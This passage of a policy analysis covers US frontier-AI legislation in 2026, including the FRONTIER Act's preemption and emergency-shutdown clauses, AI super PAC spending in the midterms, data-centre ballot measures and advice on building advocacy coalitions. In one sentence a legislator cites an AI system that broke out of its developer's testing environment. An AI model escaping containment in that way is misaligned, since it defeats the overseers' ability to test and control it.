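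The civil-rights claim was misleading because the draft expressly preserved civil-rights and employment law. The claim had some basis, since the draft might have overridden a state rule that made developers test models for bias. Viewers also would not have learned that the bill contained any safety rules.

### Leicht's charge and the case for waiting

In *The Flood*, published in July, Leicht accuses the safety coalition of rejecting real gains to protect its alliances. He blames two decisions. The coalition had bet that public concern and new state laws would keep improving the terms it could get. It had also promised to defend state laws alongside child-safety groups, unions and populists, most of whom, he argues, would never trade those laws for narrow rules on frontier models. Such an alliance is well suited to delaying a deal, but its members would struggle to agree on which terms to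 accept.

Leicht thinks the lasting damage is that legislators will be less willing to experiment. A politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or privacy may now expect attack ads after any attempt at compromise. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) also described the backlash as a warning to liberal Democrats who work with Republicans on technology. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway.

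This concession considerably weakens his charge. The draft lacked a Senate majority and Congress was approaching an election, so in June advocates gave up a small chance of getting federal audits and a larger CAISI sooner. Rejecting the draft also left SB 53 in force.

The evidence for a deterrent effect is mixed. Four House members besides the sponsors supported the June draft, and all four co-sponsored the bill that followed in July despite the advertisements, but no new co-sponsors joined them at its introduction. Trahan also carried on, and passed up a chance at a party leadership post to work on AI, according to The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027* (2026). These records would not show legislators who decided not to get involved at all.

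Those who wanted to wait rather than strike a bargain could point to public opinion. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, about three quarters of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and about six in ten Republicans wanted it more involved. Opponents of a bargain could reasonably expect candidates to notice, and could also point to what happened to the bill.

### From the June draft to the November outline

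On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's office said it was developed within the Great American AI Act framework, and the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described it as legislative text for one part of the draft. The sponsors had kept the section on frontier models and left out the workforce measures. The table compares the two texts, using Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act.

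| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must publish safety plans | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Licensed outside assessors | Required for all these companies | Required for those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending; the others need a yearly audit |
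| Emergency power | None | The commerce secretary may suspend a model's development, release or internal use |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | Left out |
| State laws overridden | All laws aimed at developing AI models | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |

Under the emergency power, the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, then a final order lasting 90 days, which could be renewed only on new evidence. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might have welcomed that rule after the improvised shutdown of Anthropic's models that summer.

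The narrower preemption clause mainly helped the safety advocates' partners. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and enforce civil-rights law, and the bill no longer threatened California's law on training data. But Trahan's summary named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targeted. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, found this ironic because the bill drew on the first two.

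ARI's reply was much friendlier than its advertisements. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the sponsors' response to critics. He objected that preemption would begin at once and never end, while the market for licensed assessors would take years to develop. He also disliked letting developers decide whether a dangerous model's benefits outweighed its risks. A safety organisation would make these objections even without partners. Carson still feared that courts might apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers, but by July the partners' demands no longer explained most of ARI's opposition.

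On 19 November Trahan published an outline of another version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach she calls "floor preemption". According to Politico's reporting, which Lau and colleagues summarise, it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. By 29 November she had not released the full text.

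Other House members have competing plans. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who helps lead the commission that rejected the June draft, introduced the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would make companies report security incidents and create a way to shut down their most powerful models. In November Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another plan. Trahan has to compete with these plans for Democratic support, which gives the coalition influence over her text even if it cannot write one itself.

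### What improved the terms

The coalition can most plausibly claim credit for the July changes to the preemption clause. The sponsors narrowed the clause within seven weeks of the protests, long before the election, and the new exceptions matched what opponents had asked for. But the sponsors also removed the end date and the whistleblower protection, both of which ARI wanted, so pressure from the coalition probably did not shape the whole revision.

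Events are a better explanation for the emergency power. In a statement released by Trahan's office when the bill appeared, its Republican co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment, which she described as that week's news. A week is very little time to draft an emergency power with its own hearings and court review, so the incident probably helped the sponsors defend a provision they had already written, perhaps in response to the alarm over Mythos in April and the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June.

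Floor preemption came later. The New Republic reported in September that the bill would still override state rules on incident reports and audits, and Trahan published her new outline 16 days after Democrats won Congress. From January she will not need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House, so she can do without Obernolte's support. The election best explains this timing, but it does not explain why Democrats would use their new majority to protect state laws. Without the coalition's campaign, some of them might have accepted the July clause in return for the safety rules. Most likely, the coalition made broad preemption unpopular among Democrats, and the election then let them act on their opposition.

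Other evidence could separate these causes. If Trahan's staff had drafted floor preemption in September or October, the election would explain less. If legislators who faced no advertisements moved towards a floor at the same time as Trahan, the campaign against her was probably not the reason. The incidents give legislators reasons to strengthen reporting and emergency powers but little reason to restore whistleblower protection, so if the final text restores it, ARI and its allies will probably deserve the credit.

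Better terms may still be harder to pass. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they need four Republicans to end debate, and Trump can veto the result. Companies want one national rulebook, but a federal floor would leave stricter state rules in force. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the real question was whether there was a "harmonized national approach" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

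At the same debate, Fiefia, who had signed the state legislators' protest in June, suggested a different division of authority. States would continue to regulate children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government would deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Blackburn's bill also treats catastrophic risk as a federal matter, so some Republicans might accept such terms. Parents and performers would keep the state laws they care about most. Safety advocates would have to decide whether federal audits and an emergency power were worth losing SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

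## Whether party allies and election money turn AI safety into a partisan issue

Any federal law on frontier models will need Republican support, yet many of AI safety advocates' most active partners in 2026 were Democratic candidates, progressive organisers and teachers' unions. Some advocates fear that Republicans will come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause and reject it. Others think that when voters already want rules, partisan attacks push politicians in both parties towards supporting those rules.

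### Backlash or pressure

Some fear a backlash because few people have time to study AI policy, so many adopt the view of a politician they trust or reject the view of one they dislike. The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope studied this kind of influence in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). They chose Trump because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on subjects such as the minimum wage. They told some Americans that he supported a liberal policy, others that he supported a conservative one, and a control group nothing about his view. Republicans who heard that Trump supported the liberal policy were about 15 percentage points more likely to support it than those in the control group.

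Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012) reports survey experiments from the 2008 presidential campaign in which an endorsement from Barack Obama or John McCain turned voters in the other party against a policy but did not win over voters in his own. Using a party label instead of a politician's name did not have this effect. A bill on testing frontier models might therefore lose Republican support if Bernie Sanders became its best-known sponsor, even if Republicans liked the text.

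Climate change is a discouraging precedent. In 1998 Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had already begun, but ten years later the gap was more than 30 points. By then Al Gore and other Democrats had become the best-known advocates of climate policy. Oil companies and conservative think tanks had also spent years spreading doubt, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the Democrats caused.

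Advocates who want more partisan pressure think mainly about politicians. Most legislators want to avoid unpopular positions because opponents can attack them for taking one. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether legislators respond to public opinion. They surveyed New Mexico voters about the governor's spending proposals and gave the district results to a randomly chosen half of the legislators in the study. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished.

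In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), garrison applies this reasoning to AI. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his "occupation" of Minneapolis after intense Democratic criticism, which hurt him because both policies were unpopular. When Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, many right-wing commentators agreed with him while saying how much they disliked him. The post argues that Trump will restrain AI companies only if the subject becomes far more prominent, and that many of the people with the largest audiences are partisan. It therefore recommends funding partisan groups on both sides.

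These examples are hand-picked, and financial markets also contributed to the retreat on tariffs. Gun control is a counterexample. In 2013, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun buyers, but the Senate bill got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Opponents of gun control were more likely to vote on the issue than its supporters. Rules for frontier models could fail in the same way.

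### The networks and their donors

Four networks spent money on AI in the 2026 congressional elections. The table draws on *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute.

| Network | Aim | Who is behind it | Use of the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission |
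| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values |
| Guardrails Alliance | To make the AI industry's political money a burden to candidates | Tech workers, the American Federation of Teachers and a professors' union | Attacks candidates the industry favours, mostly Republicans |
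| Tomorrow Together | To make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry | Strategists including Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign | Attacked only Republicans in November |

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. The method is to raise a very large fund and use it to punish candidates who favour regulation and reward friendly politicians in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Donors gave the network $125 million (Scripps News, 2026, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Its advertisements do not always mention AI. One in Texas called its candidate a "Trump conservative" and referred only to investment in American technology (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

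Public First's founders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The network has one arm for each party, which resembles Leicht's proposal for separate organisations, except that the arms share a funder. In July 2026 its non-profit, Public First Action, announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

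That summer, Citation Needed, which tracks the technology industry's political spending, showed that Public First's super PACs had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans. By Sledge's figures, about $13 million of the Democratic money went to a single candidate in a primary where every serious contender was a Democrat. Outside that race, the super PACs had spent more on Republicans.

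Anthropic has supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action has raised, according to Scripps News. A law on frontier models would regulate Anthropic, so it is helping to fund a campaign about its own regulation. Critics suspect that it wants rules that benefit its business, which would make it a bootlegger in Yandle's sense. David Sacks has repeatedly warned that leading AI companies could capture their regulators. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, noted this worry again after the election.

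Supporters can reply that Anthropic would have to obey the same rules, and that some of its largest competitors are paying to prevent them. Anthropic also stipulated that Public First Action could not spend its donation on elections, but the donation can still free other donors' money for campaigns by covering the non-profit's other work. Public First could answer the suspicion better by backing a measure that Anthropic opposed.

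The progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix lead the Guardrails Alliance, which launched with about $5 million, according to Blavity. Thomas described its purpose as stopping an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology industry. A Republican senator who reads that may well conclude the group is an opponent, whatever its position on testing AI models.

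### Who outspent whom

AI safety advocates and their partners spent more than the industry's AI super PACs in 2026, although the advocates often describe themselves as poor campaigners against a rich industry. Gage counts $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million from groups that oppose it, based on their filings with the Federal Election Commission up to 6 November.

Other totals are higher. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Bloomberg's post-election count as published by NDTV Profit, gives more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own account, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. The federal filings cover only direct spending for or against candidates for federal office, so they would leave out, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate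 for governor of Florida.

Both networks spent little compared with the wider technology industry. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, mostly on Republicans. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, also mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Donations like these give Democrats a reason to campaign against the industry even if AI safety advocates stay neutral, so AI's wealthiest supporters will be partly responsible if AI becomes a partisan issue.

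### The New York primary

The main contest between the two largest networks was the Democratic primary on 23 June for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Other groups also helped Bores, and Rogelberg (2026) put total spending by the two sides at $27 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

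Leading the Future could present Bores's defeat as a warning to anyone who sponsors an AI law. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation, and in his victory speech he rebuked both of the AI companies that had taken an interest in the seat. Bores was far from leading the race when the industry made him its first target, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought that the attack had helped him by making him better known. It is impossible to tell from a single race whether the money on each side cancelled out or whether he finished second because of one side's money.

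The primary may have harmed Leading the Future more than it helped. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The results in November

The table gives each network's record in the congressional races, using the Bloomberg report for the two largest networks and Gage for the others.

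| Network | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported 48 | 41 elected, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | Supported 17 | 10 elected |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed 4 Republicans and 1 Democrat | All lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed 6 Republicans | All lost |

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but a network can raise its success rate by choosing candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also backed likely winners. In March, two of its Texas candidates won more than half the vote in their primaries and avoided run-offs, so Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that those races "were never close". The network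 had spent about $1.26 million on them. In the general election it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

Republicans backed by the network lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage identifies. The most expensive was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, according to press reports, though Gage found only $3.2 million in federal records. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

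Public First's results differed by party. Gage lists four Democrats who won with its support, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Of the Republicans it backed, four lost and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican backed by Public First, Scott Singer. In that race, party seems to have mattered more than a candidate's position on AI.

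Party also explains most of the other results. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and voters had reasons to punish Republicans that had little to do with AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* mentions the cost of living, the war in Iran, and the tendency of a president's party to lose midterm elections. It also reports that the main super PAC for Senate Republicans spent more than $558 million and lost its five most important races. Republicans backed by Leading the Future therefore lost in the same way as many Republicans who took no money from AI companies.

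The perfect record of the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together is less impressive than it looks. Their 11 victories count the defeat of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Four of Tomorrow Together's targets were House Republicans who had won by less than four points in 2024, so a Democratic wave would probably have defeated them anyway.

The defeat of Jimmy Gomez in California is more informative because the national swing against Republicans cannot explain it. Gomez, a sitting Democrat in a safely Democratic district, lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a challenger from his own party. The Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 supporting her and attacking him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Gomez may have had other weaknesses that contributed to his loss.

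Researchers could learn more by comparing each Republican these groups attacked with Republicans they left alone who had about the same margin in 2024 and the same standing in polls before the advertisements began. If the attacks worked, the targets should have lost more ground than the others. This comparison could still mislead, because campaign groups notice weaknesses that do not appear in polls and may choose their targets accordingly. In a better test, a network would choose at random which areas received its advertisements and then compare how the areas voted.

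Earlier experiments suggest that campaign spending has little effect on how people vote in a general election. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of them in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero. Most voters in a general election follow their party. Primaries leave more room for persuasion because all the candidates belong to the same party. Representative Valerie Foushee, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly survived a primary in March with more than $1.6 million from Public First. Any effect the money had in 2026 was more likely in primaries like hers than in the general election.

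### Votes on data centres

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. Other trackers list a few more measures but also show that nearly all passed. Overall, 77 percent of voters rejected data-centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the initiatives.

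Many of the measures were milder than the headlines suggested. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) announced that all ten states had voted for bans, but its text counts at least six places that specifically banned construction. The most common limit was a threshold for electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, and some measures applied for only 180 days. Just over half of the measures were in Ohio, as Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out. Residents are also more likely to demand a vote where opposition is already strong, so the towns were not a random sample.

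These votes are still the best evidence that hostility to part of the AI industry crosses party lines. Ohio voted for Trump three times, and Kansas, where voters approved some of the strictest limits, usually votes Republican. Trump supports data centres and has said that places which reject them will become "backwards and poor", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Most Republicans nevertheless oppose new ones in their own communities. Barber and Pope found that people who knew little about politics were especially willing to follow Trump, but voters may rely on him less when they can see the building or have to pay the electricity bill. Few voters have such direct experience of a frontier model, so his opinion could influence them much more on pre-release testing.

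It is also unclear how much AI affected the vote for Congress. More than half of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a major factor, but they ranked 19th among voters' issues in a New York Times/Siena survey, according to Blaze Media's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), a conservative opinion article. Voters can call many issues a major factor when a pollster asks about each one. When exit pollsters asked for a single top concern, almost 40 percent chose the economy and nearly a third chose the state of democracy.

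### Whether the parties are moving apart

Voters in the two parties were about equally worried about AI in 2025, but the parties' campaigns have since diverged. Democrats ran no election advertisements about data centres between 2020 and 2024, but in this cycle they ran 659, plus another 387 attacking large technology companies, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026, in Hebrew). After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that halting the development of advanced AI should be at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day. Blaze Media's article gave conservatives a reason to resist, claiming that the left only wants to control the technology for itself.

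Other Republicans drew the opposite lesson from their defeat. Republican legislators came under pressure to join Democrats in supporting stricter rules before the 2028 elections, according to a Financial Times report that Al Bayan published in Arabic. Amy Kremer of Humans First said that her party had gambled on AI money and ignored its voters. Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, endorsed state AI rules although Leading the Future had spent money on him. Ben McAdams of Utah, a Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, also called for federal guardrails.

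Both camps can therefore cite evidence from 2026. Public opinion and Donalds' change of position support the advocates who want more pressure. But most Republicans in Congress have not yet had to vote on a bill about frontier models, and a backlash could appear when they do. Republicans may also accept limits on data centres and still oppose a federal agency that Democrats propose.

An inexpensive survey experiment could test the danger before that vote. Researchers would show Republican voters the same bill on pre-release testing, but tell some that Sanders sponsored it, tell others that a conservative such as Josh Hawley did, and name no sponsor to the rest. If support were much lower among those told that Sanders sponsored it, advocates would have good reason to keep him in the background. Congress may soon provide a harder test if Lori Trahan advances her revised FRONTIER Act without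 Jay Obernolte, because Republicans who supported the July version would have to decide whether to keep supporting a bill that only Democrats have rewritten.

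## How an alliance is chosen, agreed and kept

A bill can lose votes because one party dislikes its sponsor or because it contains a clause that only one partner insists on. AI safety advocates can lower both risks by deciding what they want before they look for allies. They also need to agree with those allies on how to respond if legislators offer only part of what they want.

### One measure and the people it affects

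An organiser should start with one measure that is specific enough for a lawyer to draft. "Safer AI" is too vague, but "an independent auditor must examine every frontier model before release" would do. People who worry about AI agree more readily about the dangers than about the remedies, so the members of a coalition formed around shared alarm may turn out to want different laws. Meetings to exchange plans rarely resolve these differences, because organisations have their own funders and principles and won't drop their projects after hearing about someone else's.

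Advocates should next list everyone who would gain or lose. Compulsory audits would bring work to auditing firms and reassure banks that buy AI models, but small developers would pay more relative to their income than large ones. The list should include the losers because they will look for ways to split the coalition. Advocates also need a specific request for each possible ally. A research institute can send a witness to a hearing, and a church can ask its members to phone a senator.

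*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) lists social ties among five factors critical to forming a coalition, so an advocate who knows nobody in the labour movement should look for someone a union already trusts. A research review from the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) cites a finding that coalition members offered better terms to people who shared their ideology, so advocates should expect worse terms from groups with a different ideology.

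The same review suggests that loose coalitions may need less shared ideology than those whose members work together often. This is a reason to choose the loosest arrangement that will work, such as a joint letter. Advocates should also ask whether they need a coalition at all. Most advocacy happens in partnerships, but Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners* points out that there is little empirical evidence on whether working this way makes success more likely.

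### Finding the red lines

A red line is a clause that would make a partner oppose the whole bill. Public slogans are a poor guide to them. At the December debate on state AI laws that Keith reported, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted one national approach but said that "preemption for its own sake" was not really an objective. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted Congress to match the strongest protections states had adopted.

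A strict federal law might satisfy both Schruers and Butler, because states would have little reason to add to it. An organiser who noted only that one supports preemption and the other opposes it would miss this possibility. But past conduct suggests that Schruers's association might reject a national standard as strict as Butler would like. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

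This example and its scores are invented. Five groups consider a bill on testing frontier models: an AI safety organisation, a union, a defence think tank, an association of small technology companies, and a conservative populist group. Each group scores six possible clauses from −2 to +2. A score of −2 marks a red line, meaning the group will oppose any bill with that clause. Otherwise, the group adds up its scores for the clauses in the bill. It signs a letter of support if the total is at least 1, and spends its own money and time on a campaign if the total is at least 4.

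| Clause | Safety organisation | Union | Defence think tank | Technology companies | Populist group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Independent audits | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Whistleblower protection | +1 | +2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total for these three** | **5** | **4** | **2** | **2** | **2** |
| Preemption of state AI laws | −1 | −2 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
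| Chip export controls | +1 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Visa limits for foreign AI workers | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |

All five groups would sign a letter for a bill with testing, audits and whistleblower protection. At least one would refuse if the bill also included preemption, export controls or visa limits. But only the safety organisation and the union care enough about the shorter bill to campaign for it, so the organiser will be tempted to add a provision that one of the other groups wants.

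| Bill | Campaign for it | Sign only | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, audits and whistleblower protection | Safety organisation, union | Think tank, technology companies, populists | Nobody |
| The same with preemption | Safety organisation, technology companies | Think tank, populists | Union |
| The same with export controls | Safety organisation, union, think tank | Populists | Technology companies |
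| The same with visa limits | Safety organisation, populists | Union, think tank | Technology companies |

Federal preemption of state laws would give the technology companies one set of rules, but the union wants states to keep regulating workplaces. Export controls would bring in the think tank's money and staff but lose the companies, which sell their products abroad. Visa limits would get the populists to campaign, but the companies would leave because they recruit foreign engineers, and the union would be less enthusiastic.

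Suppose the coalition has already added export controls and lost the technology companies. Adding visa limits would now drive nobody else out, so it seems harmless. The totals would be 5 for the safety organisation, 3 for the union, 3 for the think tank and 5 for the populists. The union and the think tank would stay in the coalition but stop campaigning, and the populists would care about the bill as much as the safety organisation that started it. Agenda drift can happen through a series of additions that each seem to do little harm.

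Real groups would be harder to score because they have a reason to exaggerate their objections. Someone they all trust should collect the scores in private and compare them with what each group has done before. A union with a million members and a think tank with thirty employees also count equally in the totals, so an organiser would have to work out which legislators each could influence.

The version with export controls resembles a May 2026 proposal by Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Their opinion article recommended both tighter controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Two former officials can agree on such a package more easily than organisations whose members would lose sales.

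### Agreeing the text

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals sent a joint letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) (ARI). They made three demands of any federal law on AI:

- The government, not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors should evaluate advanced models and how companies develop them, and these audits should be mandatory.
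- Federal rules should be a minimum, and states should remain free to go further.

The demand about states concerned a bargain senators were already discussing. Reuters had reported that Senate negotiators were considering a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models, and that this part of the bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. The signatories announced this non-negotiable demand before the negotiators had finished drafting the bill.

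| Type of organisation | Signatories of the Senate letter |
|---|---|
| AI safety and AI policy (8) | Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
| Consumer, democracy and technology watchdogs (7) | Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Issue One, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Tech Oversight Project |
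| Children, young people and families (3) | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies |
| Economic policy (1) | Economic Security Project Action |
| Veterans (1) | Common Defense |

The individual signatories were Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had lost his congressional primary in June, and four people who work on AI research or AI risk. No union, church or business association signed.

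The signatories said that whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots deserved attention, but did not make them conditions. They did not mention jobs, liability, chip exports, data centres or a pause, or specify which agency would write the standards or which models the standards would cover. A consumer group could sign alongside the Future of Life Institute without taking a position on the institute's aim of prohibiting superintelligence. Leaving out details made the letter easier to sign, but senators could satisfy its wording with a weak standard that covered very few models.

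The signatories also wanted more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", which is ambiguous. It might mean that both the company and outsiders should examine a model, or that somebody should examine it before the company uses it internally as well as before release. The difference matters if a company uses a dangerous model internally but never sells it. A coalition should settle such a question before it publishes, because a senator's staff may ask two members about it and get different answers.

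Yet the letter was not fully an incompletely theorized agreement, because its signatories gave a shared reason. They stated that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Consumer Reports and a conservative family-policy group both signed that statement, although three years earlier the mention of extinction had divided people who wanted to restrain the industry. Signing a letter takes little effort, however, and does not mean that Consumer Reports would spend money on preventing extinction.

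A week earlier, 28 organisations had written to President Trump asking him to publish the voluntary framework that his administration uses to review frontier models. They accepted that he might need to withhold some parts for national security. Rocco's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework* names ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, as the organisers.

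| | White House letter, 9 September | Senate letter, 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Publish the framework | Pass a law with three features |
| Signatories | 28 organisations | 20 organisations and five individuals |
| Free-market groups | Americans for Prosperity, R Street Institute | None |
| Main reason given | Public accountability | Catastrophic risk and broken promises by companies |
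| State AI laws | Not mentioned | Must survive if stricter |
| Compulsory testing | Left open | Required |

Supporters and opponents of compulsory testing can both want to know how the government tests models now. The letter to Trump also gave readers different reasons to agree. Free-market groups might care that a secret framework could favour the largest companies. Gold reports that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions (*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). The signatories also told Congress's leaders, who received copies, that legislators needed the framework to write a good law.

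Only eight organisations signed both letters, counting Demand Progress and its sister organisation as one. Americans for Prosperity and R Street were not among them. In January, both had signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asking Congress to override some state AI laws temporarily. That request would have been hard to reconcile with the Senate letter's demand on state laws, though they may also dislike compulsory audits, or they may not have been invited to sign.

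Neither letter has achieved its aim. A day after the first, CBS News reported that the framework was still hidden. On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell published an outline for a law with federal safety standards and independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The standards and audits match two of the three demands in the letter to the Senate, but Cantwell was already negotiating in September, so the letter may not have influenced her. It could matter more from January, because the Democrats' victory puts her in line to chair the Commerce Committee.

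### Who may speak for the group

Members who agree on a text still need to decide who may interpret it. The safest rule is that a spokesperson may repeat the agreed words, and anyone who says more must do so in their own organisation's name. The same rule should apply to advertising. When ARI ran its misleading advertisements against Lori Trahan in June, other opponents of her draft risked sharing the blame. A coalition could require every member to approve any advertisement that uses the coalition's name, though it would then respond slowly to news.

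The organisation that convenes a coalition also gains influence, because it usually writes the first draft. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* reports that ARI's president, Brad Carson, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led a letter on 30 July asking the White House for an independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI, Demand Progress and Public Citizen were represented on all three letters that summer. They could act quickly because they already knew one another, but a group that joined later had less chance to shape the request.

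The Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) lists governance structures, staff roles and power sharing among ten conditions that influence whether advocacy coalitions succeed. For a single letter, allies may only need to circulate a draft and set a deadline for objections. A year-long campaign needs a small committee with members from more than one camp, and a rule for making decisions when members disagree.

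### When a partial offer comes

Legislators and companies seldom offer a coalition everything it wants, and a partial offer can divide its members more effectively than a refusal. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media (2026), a child-safety group, merged two competing California ballot proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would have required companies to estimate users' ages, give parents more control and stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. Common Sense Media avoided an expensive contest with OpenAI and gained the company's support for some real protections.

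Other advocates thought the agreement conceded too much. In March EPIC (2026) joined child-safety and civil-society groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. Both sides wanted to protect children, but they disagreed about whether a partial law would lead to a better one or block it. If the groups had discussed this before OpenAI made its offer, they might still have disagreed, but they would have known how far they could act together.

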